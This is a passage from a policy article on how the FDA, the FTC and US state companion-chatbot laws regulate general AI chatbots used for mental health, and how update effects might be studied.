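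For now, the FDA's power depends on what a product is for. At the November 2025 meeting, the agency defined mental health devices as products "intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat, or prevent a psychiatric condition", according to its *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). The chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. A year later, the FDA still had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the GAO, Congress's audit office. Two companies have advertised that the agency will speed up its review of their chatbots, but a faster review doesn't mean the agency will authorise them.

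Intended use is an awkward test for a product that people use for many purposes. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* argues from the research institute's studies that language models regularly function as mental health tools, which complicates the idea of intended use. Zuckerman made a similar point about "wellness" apps, whose users can quickly go from mild worries to a crisis. Thomas Hull of the chatbot maker Slingshot disagreed and told the advisers that existing rules deal with the main risks of low-risk wellness products.

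The test may also discourage companies from collecting the evidence. If OpenAI advertised that an update prevents suicide attempts, it would come closer to describing ChatGPT as a medical device. A claim about "safe responses" carries less of that risk.

If a chatbot were classed as a medical device, the FDA could ask for a staged rollout of updates as part of a *predetermined change control plan*. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes in advance what it expects to change and how it will test each change. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA can also order studies of some devices after they go on sale, although the studies it required of OxyContin's maker took ten years.

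The advisers discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression. They wanted trials to compare it with something more demanding than a waiting list, and clear ways for patients and clinicians to report harm once it was in use. They also called for strong monitoring after release because the software would keep changing. Jacobson suggested that developers continually test their own products while the FDA audits their testing, which seems realistic for an agency that Zuckerman called understaffed.

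In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The request doesn't change any rules. According to the agency's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which AI functions count as devices. In the paper, the FDA asks how a device maker should detect and respond to another company's update to the model inside its device. This could eventually give the FDA some indirect influence over general models, since a therapy app built on one would have to be retested after an update. But Covington thinks formal policy could be months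 or years away.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against false advertising for general chatbots. It requires companies to have evidence for a claim before they make it, and for health benefits it generally expects randomised trials in people. It also considers what an advertisement implies. A company's test scores might support a claim of "fewer undesired responses", which is about text. But "safer for people in crisis" could reasonably be taken to mean fewer injuries, and no chatbot company appears to have a trial showing that for an update.

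The FTC can also demand internal documents. In October 2026 it subpoenaed two of the largest developers (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). But its rule on evidence applies only to companies that make a claim, so a company that says nothing about health doesn't have to study it.

Some state laws reach further. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares laws on chatbots that act as companions. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to detect users who express suicidal thoughts and refer them to help. Most apply only to chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over time, but those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation,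 with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. That wording seems to cover ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's position in California is less clear. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs", a description many people would apply to ChatGPT. Yet a legislative analysis of the bill contrasted general models such as ChatGPT and Gemini with apps marketed as companions, such as Replika.

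From July 2027, companies covered by the California law must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, along with their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts, and the state will publish the data. A rise in referrals could mean more users, more distress, a more sensitive detector or a more cautious model, and a yearly total would mix the effects of several updates. The law also limits the reports to the items it lists and bars anything that identifies users, so researchers can't link the reports to hospital records and companies can't use them to report health outcomes.

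Legislators could require large companies to randomise the order of major updates among consenting adults and to give an independent body the log of versions. This could be a short addition to a bill that would require independent audits, testing or public reporting. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and tracks which of them include such requirements. The addition might not apply to the most widely used chatbots, however. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have been pressing states for wording that exempts some of their key products.

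The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) notes that most evidence comes from short studies or from the companies themselves, and suggests that Congress consider funding long-term studies. With public money, researchers could recruit patients and link their records without a company's help, but they would still need the company to randomise the release and tell them who had which version.
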